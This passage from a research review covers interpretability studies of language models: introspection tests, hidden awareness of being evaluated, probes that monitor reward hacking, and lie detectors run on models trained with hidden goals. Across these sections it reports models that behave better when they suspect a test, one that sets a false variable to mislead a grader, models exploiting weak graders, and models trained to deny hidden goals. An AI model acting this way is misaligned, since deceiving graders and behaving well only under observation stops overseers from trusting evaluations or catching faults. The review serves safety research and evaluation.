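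A Claude Opus model detected a planted concept in about one in five trials and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without one, according to Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026). With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. A "yes" is therefore fairly strong evidence of a planted concept, since it is at least six or seven times as likely with one as without. A "no" is very weak evidence that no concept was planted, because a "no" also occurs in about four out of five trials with one.

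Unlike self-reports taken at face value, these numbers show that the model's report depends on its internal state at least some of the time, and how often it does not. Lindsey also found that models had some ability to distinguish their own outputs from text that researchers had inserted into their responses, but described the whole capacity as "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

Later work found similar abilities in other models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model played the assistant character that developers train it to adopt.

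*Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* describes an open model with 32 billion parameters that almost always answered "no" when asked whether a concept had been planted in it, although planting one made "yes" very slightly more probable. When the researchers explained to the model how it might gain access to its earlier states, it detected 39% of planted concepts, and false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Its choices among nine possible concepts also carried up to 1.35 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which one the researchers had planted.

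### Simpler explanations

A planted concept may change a model's answer without the model detecting anything. Adding a large, unusual pattern to the activations can disturb the whole computation and push every answer towards "yes". In an invented example, a model's log-odds of answering "yes" are −4, a probability of about 2%, both when asked about planted thoughts and when asked whether Paris is in Germany. If the disturbance adds 3 to the log-odds of every "yes", both probabilities rise to 27%. The control trials would still produce few false alarms, because no pattern is added in those trials.

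Researchers can check whether an injection pushes a model towards "yes" in general by asking it unrelated questions during the injection. *Introspection or entropy?* did this with open models and concludes that they were not reporting on their internal states in the required sense. It compares their reports to learning that you are angry by seeing your face in a mirror, which few people would call introspection. *Latent Introspection* ran a similar check and found that answers to unrelated questions changed less than answers about planted thoughts, so a general push towards "yes" may well explain some of its result but can't explain all of it.

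Adding vague, poetic or factually wrong passages about echoes and resonance to their prompts increased detection about as much as adding the accurate explanation did, so the model can't have been following the explanation as instructions. The extra text may just have weakened the model's tendency to deny that it has thoughts.

Naming the injected concept correctly is also weaker evidence of introspection than it seems, because steering a model towards bread makes it more likely to mention bread, whatever the question. When open models detected an injection, they often named the wrong concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". This is consistent with a model detecting an anomaly without identifying it. Some theories of human introspection allow for that, so these errors don't rule introspection out, but such reports would be of little use to someone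 who wants to know which concept is active in a model.

Detection can also be an isolated skill. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small open model until it detected planted concepts with 100% accuracy and named them with 84% accuracy. Training on detection alone did little to improve naming, and neither kind of training helped much with other tasks meant to draw on self-knowledge, such as controlling a concept on request. A high detection rate therefore doesn't establish that a model's other statements about itself are reliable.

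Derek Shiller brought together a year of these experiments in *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December 2026. He repeated the existing set-ups on a wide range of models and tested how much of the evidence could be explained without introspection. He also looked at how models' tendency to deny having mental states relates to their accuracy. A model that has learned to deny having thoughts will say "no" in every control trial without checking anything, so it will have no false alarms. If an injection happens to disrupt that habit, the result will look like accurate detection.

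Shiller found the results messy and concluded that such complications explain much of the apparent introspection, which weakens the case for it in general. This conclusion depends partly on Shiller not assuming that current training methods are likely to produce introspection. Someone who does assume this could accept the same results and remain more hopeful, especially since the *Latent Introspection* controls count against the simplest alternative explanation. Shiller also considers the question open. The most promising candidates are the leading companies' own models, in which outsiders cannot plant concepts. Since open models can produce similar results for simpler reasons, Shiller argues that researchers inside the companies now need to show that their models are different.

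## Unspoken awareness of being tested in deployed models

Before releasing new versions of Claude, Anthropic now looks inside them for signs that they recognise safety tests. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model mentions it.

A test predicts ordinary use only if the model behaves alike in both. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real and in 1% of those it takes to be tests. It recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 1% of real tasks for tests. An evaluator would measure a rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, although the rate in ordinary use is 9.9%. In general, if the tasks are otherwise alike,

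rate in use − rate in tests = (awareness in tests − awareness in use) × (rate when unaware − rate when aware)

The gap disappears if either bracket is zero, so recognising every test does not distort the results if the model behaves the same way regardless. Evaluators need to know how often a model recognises tests and how much that recognition changes its behaviour. The second is harder to find out.

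Models have often said that they recognise a test. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", as Fortune (2025) reported. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic chose not to publish full results from scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Its explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, was that the model had voiced its awareness in all three kinds of scenario and was probably aware in many cases where it had not said so. Evaluators had this warning because the models mentioned the tests, and would not have had it from a model that recognised them just as often but never said so.

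### From numbers to sentences and back

To look for recognition that never reaches the transcript, Anthropic used the natural language autoencoder, one of the tools that had failed to improve predictions in Karvonen's experiment. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from copies of the model they wanted to study, which they call the target. It works in four steps:

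1. The target processes some text, and the researchers record its activation h at one position in one layer.
2. A second copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives h in place of one word of its prompt and writes a few short snippets describing it.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, reads only this description and produces an estimate of the activation, ĥ.
4. The researchers calculate the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖², the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers.

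The error trains both copies. The reconstructor learns much as a probe does, through small adjustments to its weights that bring ĥ closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions that lead to a smaller error more likely. Unlike a probe, neither copy needs labelled examples, so nobody has to know beforehand what the activation contains.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues grade the result by the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction explains:

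share explained = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained it on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of ordinary texts. They asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each text broke off, which they acknowledge introduces unknown biases. After this stage the autoencoders explained 30–40% of the variation, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

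The reconstruction error does not reward plain English, so the verbaliser and the reconstructor could develop a private code in which the order of the snippets or an odd choice of words carried information that no reader would notice. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the snippets, paraphrased them and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. Each change reduced the share explained only slightly, so most of the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the sentences.

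### What the autoencoder found in Claude Opus 4.6

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 decided against blackmailing him and gave reasons that did not mention a test. The autoencoder's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

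Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives figures for larger sets of transcripts. In tests of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the descriptions showed signs of awareness of being tested in 16% of cases, though the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

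Each percentage depends on a chain of choices. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens (words or pieces of words) from the model's responses in each transcript and had the autoencoder describe the activation at each. Another language model then graded every description, and a transcript counted as aware if even one of the 50 passed. With such a rule, small error rates add up. If a fraction f of descriptions are false alarms, and they occur independently, the share of transcripts that the rule wrongly flags is

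1 − (1 − f)^50

With a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, 4.9% of transcripts would be flagged. Gorenshtein and colleagues had the same problem when they counted a patient as responsive if at least one of seven runs was positive.

Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them. The grader flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations, which by the formula above implies a false-alarm rate of at most about one in 5,000 descriptions. A 3% false-alarm rate spread evenly over all text would have flagged 78% of transcripts. The grader's mistakes must therefore fall mostly on borderline descriptions, but test transcripts may well produce more of those than ordinary conversations do.

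Coding sessions are a fairer comparison for coding tests than general conversation. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat 4% as a rough noise level. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be as high as 14%, so the 26% on SWE-bench is more clearly above noise than the 16% on the destructive-coding tests.

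The autoencoder detected awareness at rates above 5% in ten of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced any. The blackmail test was the only one where the model voiced awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, but the autoencoder detected it less often than the model expressed it. Random sampling is a likely reason. If a model mentions the test in 20 tokens of a 4,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss all 20 about 78% of the time. But the researchers also found that the autoencoder's descriptions of tokens right next to the voiced suspicion could show no sign of it. The method therefore misses awareness that the model has stated outright, so a low score is weak evidence that a model has not recognised a test.

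### Three ways to move a belief nobody can observe

No one can directly check whether Opus 4.6 believed a transcript was a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their measure indirectly. They changed things that should make the model more or less likely to believe it was being tested, and looked at whether the measure rose or fell as expected.

They first compared tests with real use, and the measure was higher on most of the tests. Besides ordinary conversations and coding sessions, the real transcripts included harmful requests and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. These resemble safety tests, so a measure that reacted only to harmful topics should have flagged many of them. The actual measure flagged few, which is probably the best evidence in the study that it reflects more than the topic.

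For the second check, they steered the model. They took the difference between its activations for a prompt saying that it was being tested and for a matched prompt that did not, then added or subtracted this direction as the model worked. On all six sets of tests, adding the direction raised the measure and subtracting the direction lowered it. This is weaker support than it looks, because a tool that describes activations should mention tests when researchers add a "being tested" direction to them, whatever the model would otherwise have believed.

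Lastly, they had Claude rewrite the prompts from 11 sets of tests to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in the lab and wanted to know which form it was. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the changes were small enough to be noise.

Rewriting an exam question also removes its exam format, so a tool that detected only the format would give the same result. The grader is supposed to exclude descriptions that merely mention a format. It rejected "Indian chemistry exam format", for example, but accepted "Consistent with swebench task format" and a remark about MMLU-style question conventions (MMLU is an exam benchmark). A model can recognise where a question comes from without having a view on whether it is being tested, since students paste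 exam questions into chatbots every day. Some of the 26% on SWE-bench may reflect this kind of recognition.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure rises and falls with the model's belief that it is being tested. A figure of 20% does not mean the model believes this 20% of the time, and sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise every figure. They recommend using the measure to compare one set of tests with another.

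An evaluator could also ask the model, "Is the preceding transcript from an evaluation?" The researchers give two reasons for preferring the autoencoder. A model asked afterwards can reread the whole transcript and connect clues it had not connected at the time, and it may not answer honestly. The autoencoder processes one activation at a time, so it has less information from which to draw new inferences. Both reasons are plausible, but the study did not compare the two methods. A comparison would be worthwhile because follow-up questions did well against probes in the experiments of Sam and colleagues.

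### False details and the choice of layer

The autoencoder often gets details wrong. When given a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text did not mention. When given a couplet about a hungry rabbit, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the couplet. Its claims were right more often when they described the general theme of a text than when they gave names or quotations, and more often when they recurred at several nearby tokens than when they appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

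The way the tool is trained may explain why. When the researchers deleted individual claims from the descriptions, losing a true claim harmed the reconstruction most, but losing a false claim on a related subject harmed it more than losing an irrelevant one. A false claim that names the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty, for example, still helps the reconstructor get close to the original activation, so training does little to remove it. Nobody knows whether the tool's claims about what the model believes are wrong as often as its claims about the text, because only claims about the text can be checked against it.

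The results also depend on the choice of layer. The researchers tried the method on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that rewarded it. An autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the network described this motive, which helped auditing agents find it. An autoencoder for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The awareness figures for Opus 4.6 come from a single layer, also two-thirds of the way through, and another layer might have given different figures.

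### Replies in Russian, a rigged tool and a false flag

Because the descriptions can be wrong, Anthropic's researchers use them mainly to suggest explanations, which they then check by other methods. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", as if the model had classified the user as a Russian writing in English. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

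They found the same pattern in five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. References to the coming language appeared long before the switch, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for signs of a hidden native language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

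The faulty data are solid evidence even if one doesn't trust the autoencoder. A developer who saw the model answer English prompts in Russian might have searched for English prompts with Russian answers and found the faulty data without the autoencoder. The descriptions added the less obvious idea that the model was guessing the user's nationality.

Another case began with a behavioural audit in which Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored its tools' results. The researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer while reading the question and later used that instead of the tool's result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each simpler component of the activations contributed to an output. A component for numbers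 ending in 91 was active before the model called the tool, and it influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

The autoencoder also produced references to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph supports their account of where 491 came from, but it provides less support for the absence of a plan. That claim rests on the lack of references to deception at earlier tokens, and in the blackmail test the autoencoder's output failed to mention a suspicion that was openly stated right beside it.

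In the third case, Claude Mythos Preview was told during a training task not to use macros (shortcuts that expand into longer pieces of code). It used one but set the variable `No_macro_used` to "True". Anyone who read the script could see that this was untrue. The descriptions also indicated a motive, because they referred to a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it. The model's written reasoning mentioned neither the grader nor any intent to mislead it.

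The researchers had no equivalent of the faulty training data for this motive, so they studied a simpler case in Opus 4.6. They asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Ordinary tests had already established that the reward was the cause. The model always gave odd numbers when the line was absent, and it gave more even ones when the reward was larger.

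The autoencoder let the researchers test how the line had its effect. They took the description of the activation at the end of that line, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", and had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's activations at that one position. This produced many more odd numbers than adding a random direction did, and every answer was still a number. The edited words mentioned only the reward, not which numbers to choose, so the model's choice seems to depend on what it represents as rewarded. But small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it in the public version of the model. The experiment makes the account of Mythos Preview more plausible but does not confirm it.

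### Suppressing the sense of being tested

Detecting awareness fills in only the first bracket of the formula at the start of this section. To estimate the second, Anthropic has suppressed the representations linked to awareness and checked whether the model misbehaved. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025, describes this in most detail.

The researchers chose 14 directions. Ten were features, simple components that an algorithm had extracted from the activations, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of sentences. One was the difference in activations between a statement that the assistant was being tested in a simulated conversation and a statement that it was having a conversation. The researchers subtracted one direction at a time at every token and left out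 any garbled responses.

Their main test was a set of 100 scenarios in which the model could do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence against itself. They also tested for research sabotage and financial crime.

| Test | Unaltered model voices awareness | Unaltered model misbehaves | Misbehaves with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
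| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the tempting scenarios, all 14 directions made the model voice awareness less often, but most raised misbehaviour by no more than five percentage points, and some did not raise it at all. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without steering, and in over 40% of the sabotage tests. Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to have improved in ways that do not depend on recognising tests, although recognising them probably contributed to its perfect scores.

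Strong steering can damage a model, and the damage itself might cause misbehaviour. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features, and the model did not misbehave once. They scaled these to match the ten features they suspected, but not the four directions from pairs of sentences, whose strengths varied. The control is therefore less convincing for those four. The 9% is also the highest of 14 results, so it tends to overstate the effect of a typical direction.

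In one example, the model played an assistant that had been passing a company's methods to students, and a gap in the logging gave it a chance to delete the files that would prove this. The unaltered model refused and did not mention a test. When steering suppressed the direction from the testing and conversation sentences, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for misbehaviour in these scenarios, and Anthropic could not rule out that the steering had simply made it reason less well.

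Suppression had a stronger effect on an earlier snapshot from the same training run. It removed nearly all of the snapshot's spoken awareness of being tested, and in some cases the snapshot then misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Since the finished model was harder to push into misbehaviour, Anthropic concluded that later training had improved the model's conduct as well as its ability to spot tests.

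Suppressing test awareness in Opus 4.6 had a similarly modest effect. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model became somewhat more willing to follow harmful system prompts and assist with misuse, while other results hardly changed. Anthropic offers two readings. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises suspicious requests, in which case it would do the same with a real criminal and refuse. In thezvi's view, it should not be very difficult to find out which is right. One way would be to suppress the same directions on real harmful requests. If the model became more compliant there too, that would support the second reading, and the steering results would overstate the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use.

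Later models recognise tests more often, but Anthropic has published less about the consequences. Its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, and that awareness of being tested had produced "only modest behavioral effects" so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, an investigating model with access to the internals reviewed each audit transcript. A judge then scored the signs of awareness from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant they were connected to a definite choice by the audited model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

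These figures come from cheema (2026), who objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives hardly any estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The objection is sound, because a judge that connects awareness to a choice is interpreting one transcript, and the model might have made the same choice without it. Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness in every sabotage test, yet suppressing that awareness changed its conduct in at most a few percent of them. METR (2026), an independent evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, also recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

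### One added line

An evaluator can also measure the effect of awareness without looking inside the model, by telling it that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) did this with a programming environment that contained a tempting shortcut. The only change was a line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

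| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line removed about four-fifths of Fable 5.2's cheating and hardly any of Fable 5.1's. Because both models saw the same words, this difference makes it less likely that the line simply reads as an instruction to behave. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

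It nevertheless gives a more direct estimate of the second bracket than any of the steering experiments. If Fable 5.2 believed the line and never suspected a test without it, awareness lowered its cheating by 27 percentage points. If it already suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, the true effect is larger. For example, if it suspected a test in a quarter of those runs and cheated in 7% of that quarter, it must have cheated in 43% of the rest to reach 34% overall.

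Fable 5.2 may cheat less on a benchmark that peralice's group is developing partly because it recognises traps. In the benchmark's environments that tempt models to cheat, it cheated in about 10% of runs, while the next best model, Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. But on an ordinary coding task that nobody had built as a trap, Fable 5.2 exploited flaws in the scoring system. From this and other runs, peralice judged that it lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

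Anyone who can send prompts to a model can repeat this experiment without risking damage to the model's reasoning. However, it can only increase suspicion, which is easy to do. A line assuring the model that the task is real may have no effect or look like another sign of a test. To find out how a model behaves when it suspects nothing, evaluators can make the test more realistic or suppress the suspicion inside the model. Internal evidence helps with both. For example, a tool such as the autoencoder can show which of several rewritten tests arouses the least suspicion. Evaluators can then run that version and judge the model by its behaviour.

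### Monitors in routine use

Audits before release cover a limited number of transcripts, whereas monitors run during training or after release. Over the year to December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, focused more on monitoring. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026), reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective as more of its thinking goes unwritten. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, behavioural evidence will get worse, so internal evidence will add more to it even if interpretability tools do not improve.

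The autoencoder takes too much compute to run on everything, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens. A probe needs only a weighted sum at each position and can run while the model is still writing. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) presents a monitor of this kind for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. The monitor uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation into a small number of active features, and simple linear classifiers trained to estimate from these features how much reward hacking is going on at each token. Unlike a check on the finished answer, such a monitor could stop a response halfway.

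A probe may add nothing when a program can check the answer. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small experiment in which Qwen2.5-0.5B learned arithmetic by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a checking program that had a deliberate bug. Probes detected almost perfectly when the model exploited the bug, but so did simple checks on the text, such as searching for a telltale string. The model had learned only crude tricks, so the experiment could not show whether probes would do better than text checks on subtle ones, which are the cases where a developer would want probes.

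Routine monitoring is harder than auditing because the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose that one response in 10,000 involves cheating, and that a probe catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million responses, it would catch 90 of the 100 real cases and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. The probe is still useful if the flagged responses are then examined more closely, because it narrows a million responses to about 10,000, which a developer might be able to check with a slower tool.

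Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating internal activity into text, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their strengths and limits as not yet well understood, and warns that some of the most useful ones could stop working as AI develops.

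## Models with planted goals: identical denials and blind audits

Nobody could check whether Claude Opus 4.6 took a transcript for a test, so Anthropic had to judge its autoencoder by indirect signs. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a hidden goal or habit into a model, teaching the model to deny it, and then seeing whether a detector or an investigator finds it. Because they know what they planted, they can count the misses and false alarms. They often call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

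Researchers know the correct answer in these tests only if training planted a hidden goal. If it produced something else, a detector that finds nothing may be working properly.

### Planting a goal and checking that it took

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, made 13 such models from two versions of Qwen, an open language model. One kind secretly assumes that the user is a woman, another invents academic citations when asked about AI safety, and another does badly at maths, but only in English. All of them deny it. The method has four steps:

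1. Write instructions that describe the behaviour and tell the model to deny it.
2. Have another language model write about 2,000 questions, some that should bring the behaviour out and some that should not.
3. Collect the original model's answers with the instructions in its prompt, have a third model edit them lightly, and drop any whose written reasoning shows no sign of the hidden belief.
4. Delete the instructions and train the model on the answers that remain.

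Cooney and colleagues wanted to test lie detectors. A lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a model trained to say that the sky is green is not lying if it has come to believe this or has learned the words as a reflex. The team examined seven families of planted models released by other groups and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

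The researchers checked their own models with tasks in which the hidden belief matters but nobody asks about it. In French, for example, the form of some verbs depends on whether the speaker is a woman, so a model that translates "I went to the bakery" for a user has to pick a gender. The newer Qwen models acted on the planted gender in 78% of such cases and the older ones in 60%. An earlier model from another group, trained to believe that its user was female, still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

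### Lie detectors that failed on trained liars

Cooney and colleagues tested several detectors on lies from ordinary models prompted to lie and on lies from models with planted goals. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the words of the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
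| Probabilities of "yes" to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The last of these needs only the model's output probabilities, not its activations, and it failed as badly as the probe on the statement. A language model that read the planted models' written reasoning scored 0.82. That score is inflated because the researchers had kept only training examples whose reasoning revealed the belief.

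The probe failed partly because of where its alarm threshold was set. The AUROC of the probe on the statement fell from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four. But the researchers had set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary replies would trigger an alarm. If the false-alarm rate stayed near 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that the probe caught about one lie in twenty. Such thresholds are fragile in general. When Cooney and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment whose probe had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, they found a mistake in the code that set the threshold. With the mistake corrected, the probe caught 73%.

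The probe on the answer to "did you lie?" performed best. It scored 0.85 on models that had the gender instructions in their prompts, so its decline on the planted versions probably comes from the training rather than the type of lie. The other two detectors did poorly even with the instructions in the prompt.

### The same denial, true and false

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI got much better results with a larger training set. Their paper, *Telling FIBS*, distinguishes two kinds of falsehood. A contextual falsehood contradicts something in the transcript, such as when a tool returns 12 and the model tells the user 15. An introspective falsehood, such as a false denial of a hidden goal, depends on what the model itself believes, so the transcript alone can't show that it is false.

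Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, because a transcript keeps the same label whichever model later processes it. The team gathered 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a falsehood. About three-quarters came from existing collections with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?". The transcript ends in a falsehood if an honest answer is followed by "No" or a false answer by "Yes". The team estimates that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. Almost all the models it later probed had written none of the text.

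They then tested whether a probe trained mainly on falsehoods that a reader could spot would also detect ones that no reader could. They trained a model to steer customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computing power, and to deny doing so. A second model, with a different planted goal, truthfully denied promoting Bird Labs. They removed the written reasoning, so each transcript held only a question and a denial. The probe told the two models' denials apart with an AUROC of 0.995. At one alarm threshold, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

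The probe was a small transformer that took in six layers of activations for every word of the final exchange. In most of their tests, the researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and wrote in the model's answer for it, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The score is the difference:

contrast = probe's score with "Yes" − probe's score with "No"

The contrast should be high after a lie, because "Yes" is then a second lie and "No" is the truth, and low after an honest denial. Subtracting the scores also cancels out anything else in the transcript that affects both equally.

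Two models with different weights will differ internally for many reasons besides honesty. The probe had not trained on these models' denials, so it could not have learned which model was which, but a single model is a better control. The Bird Labs model has its goal only when a line in its prompt marks the customer as "enterprise". With that line, it recommended Bird Labs in answer to 158 of 159 questions about renting computing power. When the line said "free", it never recommended Bird Labs, and its denials were true.

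Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the model's denials of the Bird Labs goal with its honest denials of other goals. The probe's AUROC was 0.997 for enterprise customers and 0.75 for free customers. At the same alarm level, the probe flagged only 2% of the Bird Labs denials for free customers. A probe that reacted only to the topic would have flagged them about as often as it did for enterprise customers. The AUROC of 0.75 suggests that the topic, or some trace of the goal, still raises the scores a little.

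An auditor who tested the model as a free customer would have found hardly any sign of the goal in its activations or its answers. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different character for each type of customer, and that only one of these characters has the goal to lie about.

### Asking the model instead

No reader of the transcripts could have matched the probe on those denials, since the same words were true from one model and false from the other. But an evaluator who can put another question to the model has a further option. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and, without looking at any activations, computed

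self-report = ln(probability of "No") − ln(probability of "Yes")

After a lie, a model may give both "Yes" and "No" a higher probability than it would after an honest answer. The table compares this score with the probe on eight models with planted goals, seven of them made by Cooney's team. The last two columns show the share of lies caught at a threshold that flags 2% of honest denials as lies.

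| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Caught by probe | Caught by self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Deflects requests that harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
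| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Fails maths questions in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

Each method had the higher AUROC on four of the eight models, and the medians were almost equal, at 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for self-report. The activations therefore do contain privileged information, but much of it also appears in the output probabilities when the model is asked the right question. Sam and colleagues' follow-up questions had worked similarly. Because the two methods succeed on different models, adding the probe to self-report might still improve on self-report alone.

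If one denial in ten is a lie, then at the median rates a flag from the probe raises the probability of a lie from 10% to 69%, and no flag lowers it to about 6%. Even these figures assume that the auditor can set the probe's alarm level correctly. The researchers set it for each model using denials they knew to be honest. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model has no such denials, and Cooney's results show that an alarm level based on other text can perform badly.

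The probe did worst on the maths model. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that this model doesn't believe it has the goal unless maths has come up, and they note that a separate tool for answering questions about activations also did worst on it. When they put a maths question and the model's own wrong answer earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. But a reader can check that answer, so the denial had become partly a contextual falsehood, the kind the probe was trained on. They had also kept only lies in which the model's written reasoning stated the goal. Their explanation may still be right, but if a lie the probe misses can count as evidence that the model lacked the belief, the planted answer no longer tests the probe.

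### Why the later probe did better

On the seven models that both teams tested, Hollinsworth and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for Cooney's best probe, but they left in the written reasoning, which states the goal outright. With the reasoning removed and the follow-up question added, as in the table above, the median for the same seven models is 0.90. The improvement is therefore real, although the two teams also used different questions and different honest answers for comparison.

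Simple single-layer probes trained on the new data scored between 0.74 and 0.86 at the deeper layers, so a good part of the gain comes from using several layers and all the words of the exchange. The rest may come from the larger and more varied training data or from changes in the test, and the researchers have not separated these effects. Cooney's negative result still holds for the probes of the time, but it was too early to conclude that activations hold little evidence of trained lying.

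Probes trained on the same data also detected sabotage by AI agents slightly better than language models that saw only the agents' actions, and the probes used far less compute.

### Falsehoods on political subjects

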